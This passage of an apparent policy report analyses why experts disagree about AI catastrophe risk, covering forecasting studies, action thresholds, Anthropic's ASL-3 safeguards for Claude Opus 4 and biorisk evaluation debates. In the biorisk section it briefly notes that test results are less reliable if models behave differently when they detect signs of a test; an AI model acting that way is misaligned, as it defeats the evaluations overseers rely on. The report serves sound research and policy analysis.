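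The question about the alignment researchers was the most informative one for the concerned group as a whole. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Each group would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, and doubt that they would simply be deferring to their peers. But the median skeptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers became less worried (a likelihood ratio of 1).

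Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Finding out whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or whether the government had required testing of AI systems before deployment, would not change the median person's risk estimate in either group. Both groups thought AI would more likely than not reach a certain programming milestone by 2030, but the median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.12% whether or not it did. The rapid progress in AI programming since 2023 has therefore probably done little to settle this dispute.

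Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecast. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. In the concerned group, six expected to become less worried and five expected to become more worried.

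Near-term events therefore explained little of the disagreement, but the 5% figure is rough. The organizers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once. It's also hard to predict how an event would change one's mind. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on whether AI would kill people in two escalating incidents by 2030, their median forecast of catastrophe if that happened was 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their forecast if no such incidents occurred.

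A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%.

### The next thousand years

The groups had more in common in their views of the more distant future, which was the third possible explanation for their disagreement. Both expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the concerned group 40%.

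| When one of these harms happens | Skeptics, median | Concerned, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The first three rows don't add up to the last because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.

The two groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The 405-year gap between the medians matters more to a government deciding how urgently to act than the ten-point gap between 30% and 40%.

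The groups also agree more here because the question is broader. On AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, the medians were still 0.02% for the skeptics and 12% for the concerned. But the skeptics saw a higher chance than the concerned, 4% compared with 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100.

Nobody has a record of accurate thousand-year forecasts, so the 30% and 40% are better evidence about how these people think than about the year 3023. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from May and June 2026, found agreement over a shorter period. Both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

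### Which claim is extraordinary

The last explanation was that the disagreement went beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

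They also reasoned from opposite default outcomes. Many skeptics thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Several concerned participants thought that a long series of things would have to go right for it to survive. This difference alone can produce an enormous gap. Imagine four independent challenges on the way to advanced AI, each with a 30% chance of going badly:

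> catastrophe only if all four go badly: 0.3^4 ≈ 0.8%
>
> catastrophe if any one goes badly: 1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

Two people could agree on all of these probabilities and still be 75 percentage points apart. They would do better to argue about whether one failure is enough than to refine the 30%.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted real-world demonstrations and thought the world was too complicated for such theories to predict. Each group knew its preferred approach had failed in the past. Rosenberg and colleagues think these differences contribute to the disagreement, but they don't know where the differences come from. They suggest training, personality and social incentives as possible sources but didn't measure them.

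Some evidence about which approach works better may be available in a few years. Most of the collaboration's questions and some questions from the earlier tournament will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views of long-term existential risk. If they do, that will be a reason to give their views more weight, though it won't prove that they can also forecast well as far ahead as 2100.

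### What podcast guests disagree about

The collaboration took months and involved only 22 people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing conversations. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded over the eight years to March 2026. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and others, often for two or three hours.

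They had large language models summarize what each guest said about AI's effects on people and society, then break each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- **Factual:** what is or has been the case, such as that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.
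- **Forecast:** what will happen, such as that AI systems will keep improving and start to modify themselves.
- **Causal:** what leads to what, such as that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages before its owner sees them.
- **Definitional:** what a term covers, such as whether a bond with a chatbot counts as a relationship.
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad, such as that contact with real people is preferable.

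The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and judged whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises. They labeled a conflict a "root" if it would remain after the two speakers settled their other differences. The table shows the average share of root conflicts by type.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
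|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% of all conflicts, root or not |

Definitions make up the small remainder in the first two debates. The speakers used many facts but rarely disagreed about them. In the arguments about existential risk, for example, 38.6% of the premises were factual, compared with about half that proportion of root conflicts.

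The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and other AI systems to be available to contain any failure. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and argues that humanity would get no second chance. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

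In the debate about relationships, by contrast, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, argues that AI companions can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that people feel less lonely, but he questions whether an artificial partner can provide what people value in a human one. Measuring loneliness won't settle that question. But this debate was small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and its share of value conflicts was not significantly higher than expected from its share of value premises.

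Many apparent opponents held compatible views. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of the pairs on jobs and 26% of those on relationships. For example, an optimist who thinks chatbots comfort isolated old people and a pessimist who thinks they discourage teenagers from making friends could both be right.

### How far to trust the podcast results

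Fridman chose the guests, and they answered his questions rather than each other's. The recordings cover eight years, so a pair may combine a forecast made before ChatGPT with one made long after it. Some of the apparent disagreement between two people may come from differences in what each could have known at the time.

The large number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk come from just 193 conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. But one guest can contribute several conclusions, so their margins of error may still be too narrow.

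The language models also had to infer much of the reasoning. They supplied at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions, and more than two-fifths of the evaluative premises were also unstated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. However, the students compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and their check didn't cover the later classification of conflicts between speakers.

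Two of the premise types, forecasts and causal claims, are also hard to tell apart. "AI will put millions out of work" is a forecast, and "AI puts people out of work by doing their jobs more cheaply" is a causal claim, but a speaker might use either sentence to make the same point. The combined share of causal and forecast conflicts, about 66% for existential risk and 86% for jobs, is therefore more reliable than the split between them.

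### Stated reasons and actual causes

Koçak and colleagues see the collaboration as independent support for their main result, that disputes about AI risk are mostly about causes and forecasts rather than values. The two studies do agree on this. Forecasts matter a great deal in the podcast arguments, while events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement in the collaboration. These findings are compatible if the important forecasts concern later decades.

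The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the collaboration asked people how likely a catastrophe was. People can answer that without saying how bad it would be or what they would sacrifice to prevent it, so a conflict over values was unlikely to show up. The podcast study is limited in a different way, because none of its five types covers how much a speaker trusts long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed differences in that trust throughout their project.

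Neither study can show that the reasons people give are what led them to their conclusions. Koçak and colleagues note that they analyze expressed reasoning, which may differ from a speaker's private reasoning. A person may form a view because of temperament, colleagues' opinions or a vivid early impression, and find arguments for it afterward. Speakers also adapt to their audience. On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 versus 5.47), and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder.

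One way to test whether a stated reason is the real basis for someone's view is to ask whether they would change their mind if it turned out to be false. The collaboration offers a partial example. Several concerned participants cited instrumental convergence, the idea about shared intermediate goals that Field asked about. Yet the median concerned participant would forecast a 21% risk whether or not researchers published at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030. This could mean that the idea was never the real basis for their worry. The question may also have been a poor test, because one participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and the group already considered them likely.

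If an expert's stated reasons aren't the real causes of their view, refuting those reasons may not change the expert's mind. It can still help undecided listeners, whom Koçak and colleagues mainly hope to inform. A listener who learns that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether failures would be recoverable knows what evidence to look for, even if that evidence would persuade neither man.

People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe may still favor the same policy. One skeptic in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

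## How much proof is required before acting

A 1% chance and a 25% chance of disaster can call for the same response, depending on the response's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a countermeasure's expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If the threshold is below 1%, someone who forecasts 1% and someone who forecasts 25% both have reason to act. People who share a forecast may still disagree about acting because they assess the countermeasure differently.

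### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and a countermeasure costing C would prevent a fraction e of that loss. If the disaster has a probability p, the countermeasure prevents p × e × L of harm on average. It is worth taking when this is more than it costs:

> p × e × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (e × L)

In an invented case, a countermeasure costs $10 billion and would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss. The threshold for acting is then a 2% probability of the loss ($10 billion ÷ $500 billion). In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned group. The countermeasure would prevent $0.6 billion of harm on average at 0.12% and $100 billion at 20%, so the skeptics should reject it and the concerned group should want it. If it cost only $0.5 billion, the threshold would be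 0.1% and both groups should want it.

The next table shows four officials who all put the probability at 1%.

| What the official believes | Cost | Share prevented | Loss | Threshold | Act at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $10 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 2% | No |
| The measure is cheap | $0.5 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.1% | Yes |
| The measure works badly | $10 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 10% | No |
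| The disaster would be worse | $10 billion | 50% | $10 trillion | 0.2% | Yes |

More research on the probability would not necessarily bring these officials together, since they already agree about it.

By the same formula, someone who won't support a measure until the danger is 95% certain is treating its cost as 95% of the harm it would prevent. That may be right for a ban on a useful technology that does modest harm, but it's hard to defend for a cheap filter that might help prevent a pandemic. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce an effect, because they don't want to publish false findings. An official also has to consider the harm from missing a real danger, so a lack of proof doesn't settle whether to act.

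### What the formula leaves out

The threshold for acting depends on how people value the loss. If a disaster would kill 100,000 people, an official who values each life at $10 million counts a loss of $1 trillion, and the threshold for the $10 billion measure is 2%. An official who values each life at $2 million counts a loss of $200 billion, which raises the threshold to 10%. If the loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, the threshold would be 0.02%, and even the skeptics' 0.12% would exceed it. Human extinction would presumably be a greater loss than that.

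This reasoning can justify too much. If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold for acting is almost zero, and anyone who can describe a terrible disaster can demand money to prevent it. Such demands are usually weakest on e, the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, because few people know how to halve the harm from a threat that nobody understands.

The formula also ignores who bears the losses. A restriction on chatbots might set biologists back by months while mostly benefiting other people, and adding up the losses and benefits doesn't make that fair.

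Its most serious omission is that it offers only two choices, acting now or never, when officials can often wait for better evidence. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a new AI model would lead to the $1 trillion disaster and a 97% chance that it is harmless. Acting now gains $5 billion on average (3% of $500 billion, minus the $10 billion cost). A perfect test that took a year would save the government the $10 billion if the model proved harmless, but some of the protection might be lost during the wait. The table gives the average gain, compared with doing nothing, for someone who puts the danger at 3% and someone who puts it at 20%.

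| Decision | Danger at 3% | Danger at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $5 billion | $90 billion |
| Wait a year, losing none of the protection | $14.7 billion | $98 billion |
| Wait a year, losing a tenth of it | $13.2 billion | $88 billion |
| Wait a year, losing all of it | $0 | $0 |

If waiting loses a tenth of the protection, the first person should wait for the test and the second should act now, even though both their estimates are above the 2% threshold and both trust the test. If waiting loses all of the protection, both should act now. A developer about to publish an open-weight model is close to this last case.

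Real tests are also less informative than this one. Hong and colleagues calculated that Active Site's laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If the test in the third row had the same 36% chance of finding a real danger, waiting would be worth about $4.8 billion to the person at 3%, slightly less than acting at once.

Countermeasures can be irreversible too. A company can switch off a filter that proves unnecessary, but if a government bans a line of research, the researchers may have left by the time it lifts the ban. The case for waiting is strongest when the measure would be hard to undo but the harm would be easy to undo.

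### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and security measures against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards but "could not rule out the need".

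Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that level, so the burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe.

Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4 was suggestive. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic had also run, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of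 Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the model, the internet group scored 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. That is a 2.53-fold improvement, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8-fold. With the internet group at 25%, the Opus group would have reached the limit at 70%, which is within its margin. The trial therefore couldn't show which side of the limit the model was on.

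Anthropic argued for using the safeguards without proof because a biological attack could do extreme harm, the company's tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help an attacker, and the safeguards were not too burdensome.

Anthropic defended its view of how severe biological risk from language models could be in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get. Anthropic describes the risk as low-probability and high-impact, and says its own staff debate how large it is. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the argument, because a low probability can still be high enough to justify a modest precaution.

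The safeguards' drawbacks did seem fairly small. Anthropic expected the filters to add a moderate amount to its computing costs and sometimes to block legitimate questions. Vetted organizations could get exemptions, and the company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model didn't need them. Even if Claude Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic had other reasons to start early. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model needed them, and it expected to improve them through use.

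The weakest premise is that Anthropic could not rule out the danger. Nobody can rule out that a chatbot will help a terrorist, or that a filter will delay a vaccine, so the same reasoning could justify either a restriction or its removal. The argument needs a rough threshold for how likely the harm has to be. In practice, Anthropic's standard could be met. The company judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, did not need ASL-3, and that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next level up. But it wasn't clear to outsiders why the company had set its limits where it did.

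Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined this decision for the research group Epoch AI. They reviewed eight developers' biological tests and found no strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to make weapons. Most of the tests did not measure hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, and developers often published too little to show what the tests did measure. Ho and Berg still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in its decision. They argue that a low score on a hard biology test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. By 2025 models were scoring highly on most of the public tests, so those tests could no longer provide much reassurance. Reassuring results are also less reliable if models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

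Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company was concerned about a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Other developers also acted in 2025 without waiting for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning in its tests.

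### The critics' case

A year earlier, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had argued that the evidence was too weak to support the concern. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review co-written by Hooker that found no immediate risk, they say that a claim about AI and biological risk requires a sound threat model (an account of how AI would lead to harm) and a robust way to test it. They conclude that researchers had neither. One early study, for example, had let students without scientific training plan an attack with chatbots but had no comparison group using only the internet. Better-controlled studies had found no statistically significant effect. Getting information is also only one early step toward an attack, and they cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later steps.

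Some experts quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but it leaves out the consequences of being wrong, which matter when deciding whether to act. For example, a homeowner doesn't need extraordinary evidence of a fire to buy a smoke alarm, because an undetected fire could be deadly.

They also overstate what the studies show in places. They write that the available evidence suggests chatbots do not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, but the studies were too small to rule out a meaningful increase. Their call for tests of the whole process, rather than of knowledge alone, is better supported. They also write that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of harm.

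In 2023, experts and AI executives warned that chatbots could make bioterrorism easy, and some people proposed a new federal regulator or a ban on open-source language models. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that when researchers looked more closely, they found that chatbots added little to what was already available. The think tank says early regulation would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer, so governments should rely on biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

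ITIF's conclusion about a ban is stronger than its argument about the danger. Suppose a disaster would cause a $1 trillion loss, and a $100 billion ban on open-source models would prevent only a tenth of it, because attackers could use other models or none. Even if the disaster were certain, the ban would only break even. A $0.5 billion filter that also prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth its cost if the probability of disaster were above 0.5%. ITIF could be right about the ban and Anthropic right about the filter even if they agreed on that probability.

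But ITIF drew a lasting lesson from studies of one generation of models. It cited the RAND red-team exercise as showing that current models did not increase the risk, although the researchers had warned that their results could not rule out an increase. As far as anyone can tell, waiting did little harm in 2023 because the models of the time were poor guides to laboratory work, but that doesn't tell us how much harm waiting would do with better models.

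Demanding proof of harm also affects how much evidence there will be. If governments restrict only models that someone has shown to be dangerous, a developer has less to fear if it runs no trials. If developers must show that a model is safe enough, they have a reason to pay for good tests. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's planning trial and none by six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier models, so neglect alone doesn't explain their absence from the list, but people were worried about their newer models.

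### What researchers have learned since

Active Site's trial had the clear controls and realistic conditions that Peppin and colleagues had asked for, and it found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. This supports the critics' view that high scores on computer-based tests exaggerate what a beginner can do in the laboratory. The planning trial that worried Anthropic and the trials that reassured ITIF had measured only written plans.

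Yet the laboratory results would probably not have changed Anthropic's decision. They did not rule out a doubling of novices' successes, which would be significant help. They also came out in February 2026, nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own laboratory pilot in 2024 had been even less conclusive. It found no benefit from Claude, but it had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks.

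Computer-based tests, by contrast, have weakened ITIF's claim that chatbots add little to what anyone can find online. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices much more accurate on biology questions. These results don't show, however, that more people can make a weapon.

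Some prominent scientists remain doubtful. The Congressional Research Service quotes the chemist and Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna, who said in June 2026 that she wasn't seeing chatbots come up with "a brand-new idea" in biology. This is a reason to worry less about new pathogens, but copying a known virus wouldn't require a new idea.

Peppin and colleagues seem most farsighted in advising a focus on models built for biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many such tools are also open-weight. By the threshold argument, an easy precaution before releasing a biological tool may be worth more than another filter on a chatbot that already has several, even though the National Academies committee found that the biological tools of early 2025 could not design a new virus.

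### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. It arises because AI changes faster than the evidence about its risks. The evidence lags partly because good studies take time while models improve from month to month, and partly because developers know things governments don't, such as what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models perform. Legislation is even slower, since major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

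Rules based on computing power show how an early measure can go wrong. Some apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This was a reasonable way to identify the most capable models when developers improved them mainly by making them larger. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power each time it answers a question. A rule that counts only the computing power used in training can therefore miss a dangerous model, and the regulator may need years to change the rule.

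With jobs, the main difficulty is deciding when to act. Evidence of AI's effects will probably emerge gradually, and the applications that displace workers often also raise productivity. A government may obstruct useful technology if it responds to the first weak signs, but if it waits for clear statistics, it will act too late to help some displaced workers.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are useful whoever is right. Governments in China, the European Union and the United States have called for steps to produce evidence faster, and have begun to introduce some, such as safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Skeptics can support these steps to expose exaggerated claims, and worried people to detect danger. The steps impose some burden, but much less than a ban, and governments can tighten or drop other measures as the results come in.

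### Tying measures to observed capabilities

People who disagree about the future can still agree now on what they would do if a particular capability appeared. A National Academies committee recommended this kind of "if-then" strategy to the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the committee's examples.

If researchers clearly link viral sequences to disease severity, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk that it could be used to make a weapon. The University of Virginia author favors this approach because it avoids restrictions based on speculation. Because models can't learn without data, new datasets also give an early signal of what models might become able to do.

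Every "then" in these examples is a decision to watch or assess rather than restrict. AI developers use the same if-then structure for stronger measures. Anthropic says it designed its 2023 policy for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. The policy requires stricter safeguards for a model that passes a capability threshold.

Promising to act if a capability appears suits people who disagree, because a skeptic who expects it never to appear gives up little by making the promise. But both sides have to accept that the trigger is real evidence of risk. A skeptic at 0.12% would need evidence that multiplied the odds by about 17 to reach the 2% threshold in the first example. Even the best crux in the 2023 collaboration would barely have changed the estimate of Blake, the skeptic in the typical pair. Yael, the concerned participant, was already far above 2% and would probably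 have seen waiting for the trigger as an unnecessary delay.

The main objection is that people may notice the trigger too late. Suppose a careful trial takes a year and new safeguards take another six months to build. A developer that waits for the trial to show danger before it starts building will leave people exposed for at least 18 months after the capability appears. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times in 18 months. Testing can also become slower when speed matters most, because Anthropic says models near its thresholds take longer to assess.

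*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a Centre for the Governance of AI post on the Active Site trial, says that rigorous randomized controlled trials (RCTs) don't fit into companies' release schedules and recommends running them separately, ideally every six months. It also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and think in advance about which results would lead them to switch the safeguards on.

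Another answer is to set the trigger earlier. Anthropic's if-then rule for Claude Opus 4 applied if the company could not rule out the dangerous capability, even without proof that the model had it. An earlier trigger gives people more time but causes more false alarms, so it best suits cheap, reversible measures.

Vague triggers cause delay as well. In February 2026, less than a year after the committee's report, Bengio and colleagues described an experiment in which a biological AI model had generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, one that infects bacteria, not people. Officials could disagree about whether this meets the committee's condition about generating a new virus, since one success with a bacterial virus may not count as "predictable" generation. The committee's prescribed response is only to assess the risk, so officials could do that without settling the argument.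 If the response were a ban, they would have to settle it first.

A company can also change its promises before it has to keep them. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A government considering whether to delay legislation because companies have made if-then commitments therefore has to estimate both how likely the dangerous capability is to appear and how likely the companies are to keep their commitments under commercial pressure.

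## How decision-makers can use assessments that conflict

A government that doesn't want to rely on companies' promises still has to decide what to do with reports that disagree. It could average them, or trust the institution it knows best, but either way its officials might never find out what the disagreement is about. It would do better to work in this order:

1. Restate each assessment as an answer to the same question.
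2. Convert whatever figures the reports allow.
3. Find the inputs that still differ.
4. Ask whether the remaining difference changes the decision.
5. If it does, combine the estimates, look for more evidence, or choose a measure that works tolerably well whoever is right.

The first four steps often make the fifth unnecessary.

### Two reports on one rule

A health ministry considering a rule that would require strong biological safeguards on every chatbot might read two reports. One gives a 10% chance of a major biological attack within five years. The other finds that the newest chatbot adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk each year.

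The rule would cover every developer, so the ministry needs to know how much all chatbots together add to the annual risk. Neither headline answers that, but the details of both reports do:

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 10% | 0.1 points |
| What it measures | All attacks, over five years | One chatbot compared with its rivals, over one year |
| Other figures in the report | Annual risk without chatbots: 1.5% | Annual risk that rival chatbots add: 0.3 points |
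| Conversion | 10% over five years is 2.1% a year; 2.1 − 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.1 |
| Annual risk that all chatbots add | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

A hundredfold difference has shrunk to a ratio of three to two, and the ministry then looks for the source of what remains. Both reports estimate that chatbots raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, but the forecast is three attempts per decade in the first and two in the second. The remaining difference comes from the expected number of attempts, so another laboratory trial wouldn't resolve it.

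Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion and the rule would prevent half of the added risk. The rule is then worth $3 billion a year on the first report's figures and $2 billion on the second's. If it costs $1 billion a year, the ministry should adopt it whichever report is right. If it costs $2.5 billion, the right choice depends on the number of attempts, so the ministry has a good reason to pay for research on how many attempts to expect.

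Reports often leave out the figures needed to convert one estimate into the terms of another. For example, nobody can work out the risk of disease outbreaks from the Delphi panel's 21% for "weapons and cyberattacks". In such cases, an official should record the two estimates as answers to different questions rather than combine them.

It also helps to write down the question before reading the results, because someone who already knows the headline figures can word the question to favor one of them. Zhang compares specifying an attacker before a test to medical researchers filing their analysis plans before a trial.

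### What the sustainability ratings show

Differences in scope explain only part of the disagreement among agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and traced the divergence to three sources:

| Source of divergence | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
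| Measurement | One agency judges labor practices by a company's written policies, another by the number of incidents | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

Giving all the agencies the same weights would have removed little of the divergence, so they did not mainly disagree about what matters most. The three sources of divergence do overlap, however, since leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

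Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories. An assessor who already considers an AI developer careless might likewise mark down its filters, security and testing. A reader would then mistake one opinion for three separate criticisms. An institute could check for this by hiding the developer's name from the people who grade each safeguard.

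The percentages describe company ratings, and the shares for AI risk could be quite different. AI risk estimates often multiply their inputs, which allows a simpler calculation. Suppose one assessor expects ten attacks a year, a 1% chance of success and $10 billion of harm per success, or $1 billion a year. Another expects one attack, a 2% chance and $1 billion of harm, or $20 million a year. The first estimate is 50 times the second:

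> 50 = 10 (attacks) × ½ (chance of success) × 10 (harm)

If both assessors accepted the 1% chance of success, the ratio between their totals would grow from 50 to 100. A study of success rates could therefore settle one of their three disagreements but leave their totals further apart. Research on the number of attacks or the harm from each would do more to bring the totals closer.

### Should every expert count equally?

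When a difference between estimates would change the decision, officials may want to combine them, which requires deciding how much weight each deserves. Philosophers have debated a version of this problem, which they call peer disagreement. In David Christensen's example, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. You calculate in your head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in $43, and about equally confident in both answers.

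This is the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga also defends. For Elga, someone is your peer on a question if, before learning what they think, you would have expected the two of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Disagreeing with a peer is no reason to favor yourself. Christensen adds that any reason for discounting the other person must be independent of the dispute. For example, you may discount your friend's answer because your friend has been drinking, but not because it differs from your own answer of $43.

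Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose that evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they both settle on 80%. Kelly doesn't see how two mistakes could make 80% reasonable. He thinks a peer's belief is one more piece of evidence to weigh along with the original evidence. A person who read the original evidence correctly may therefore have to adjust their estimate less than someone who misread it.

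Whether AI experts are peers is disputed. Superforecasters and specialists had similar records in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is an independent reason to treat them as peers on short-range questions, but not on the risk of extinction. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion also disagree about many related questions, so each side may have grounds for thinking the other less reliable. The dispute about AI risk is similar, since the two sides also disagree about the pace of progress and how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

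An official who isn't on either side can use both views. The official should first look for faults in each assessment, for the reason Kelly gives, and equal weights are a sensible default if none turn up. For example, the simulated experts who predicted less harm from AI-assisted espionage gave suspiciously narrow ranges, so a reader can discount their estimate without taking a position on espionage.

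The number of experts also matters less than it seems. If *n* experts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

> n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. Eleven experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones (11 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.8). Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk, but there are reasons to expect a substantial one. Nine of the 11 skeptics in the 2023 collaboration were superforecasters, and staff at a single funder recommended many of the concerned participants.

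### Pooling 0.12% and 20%

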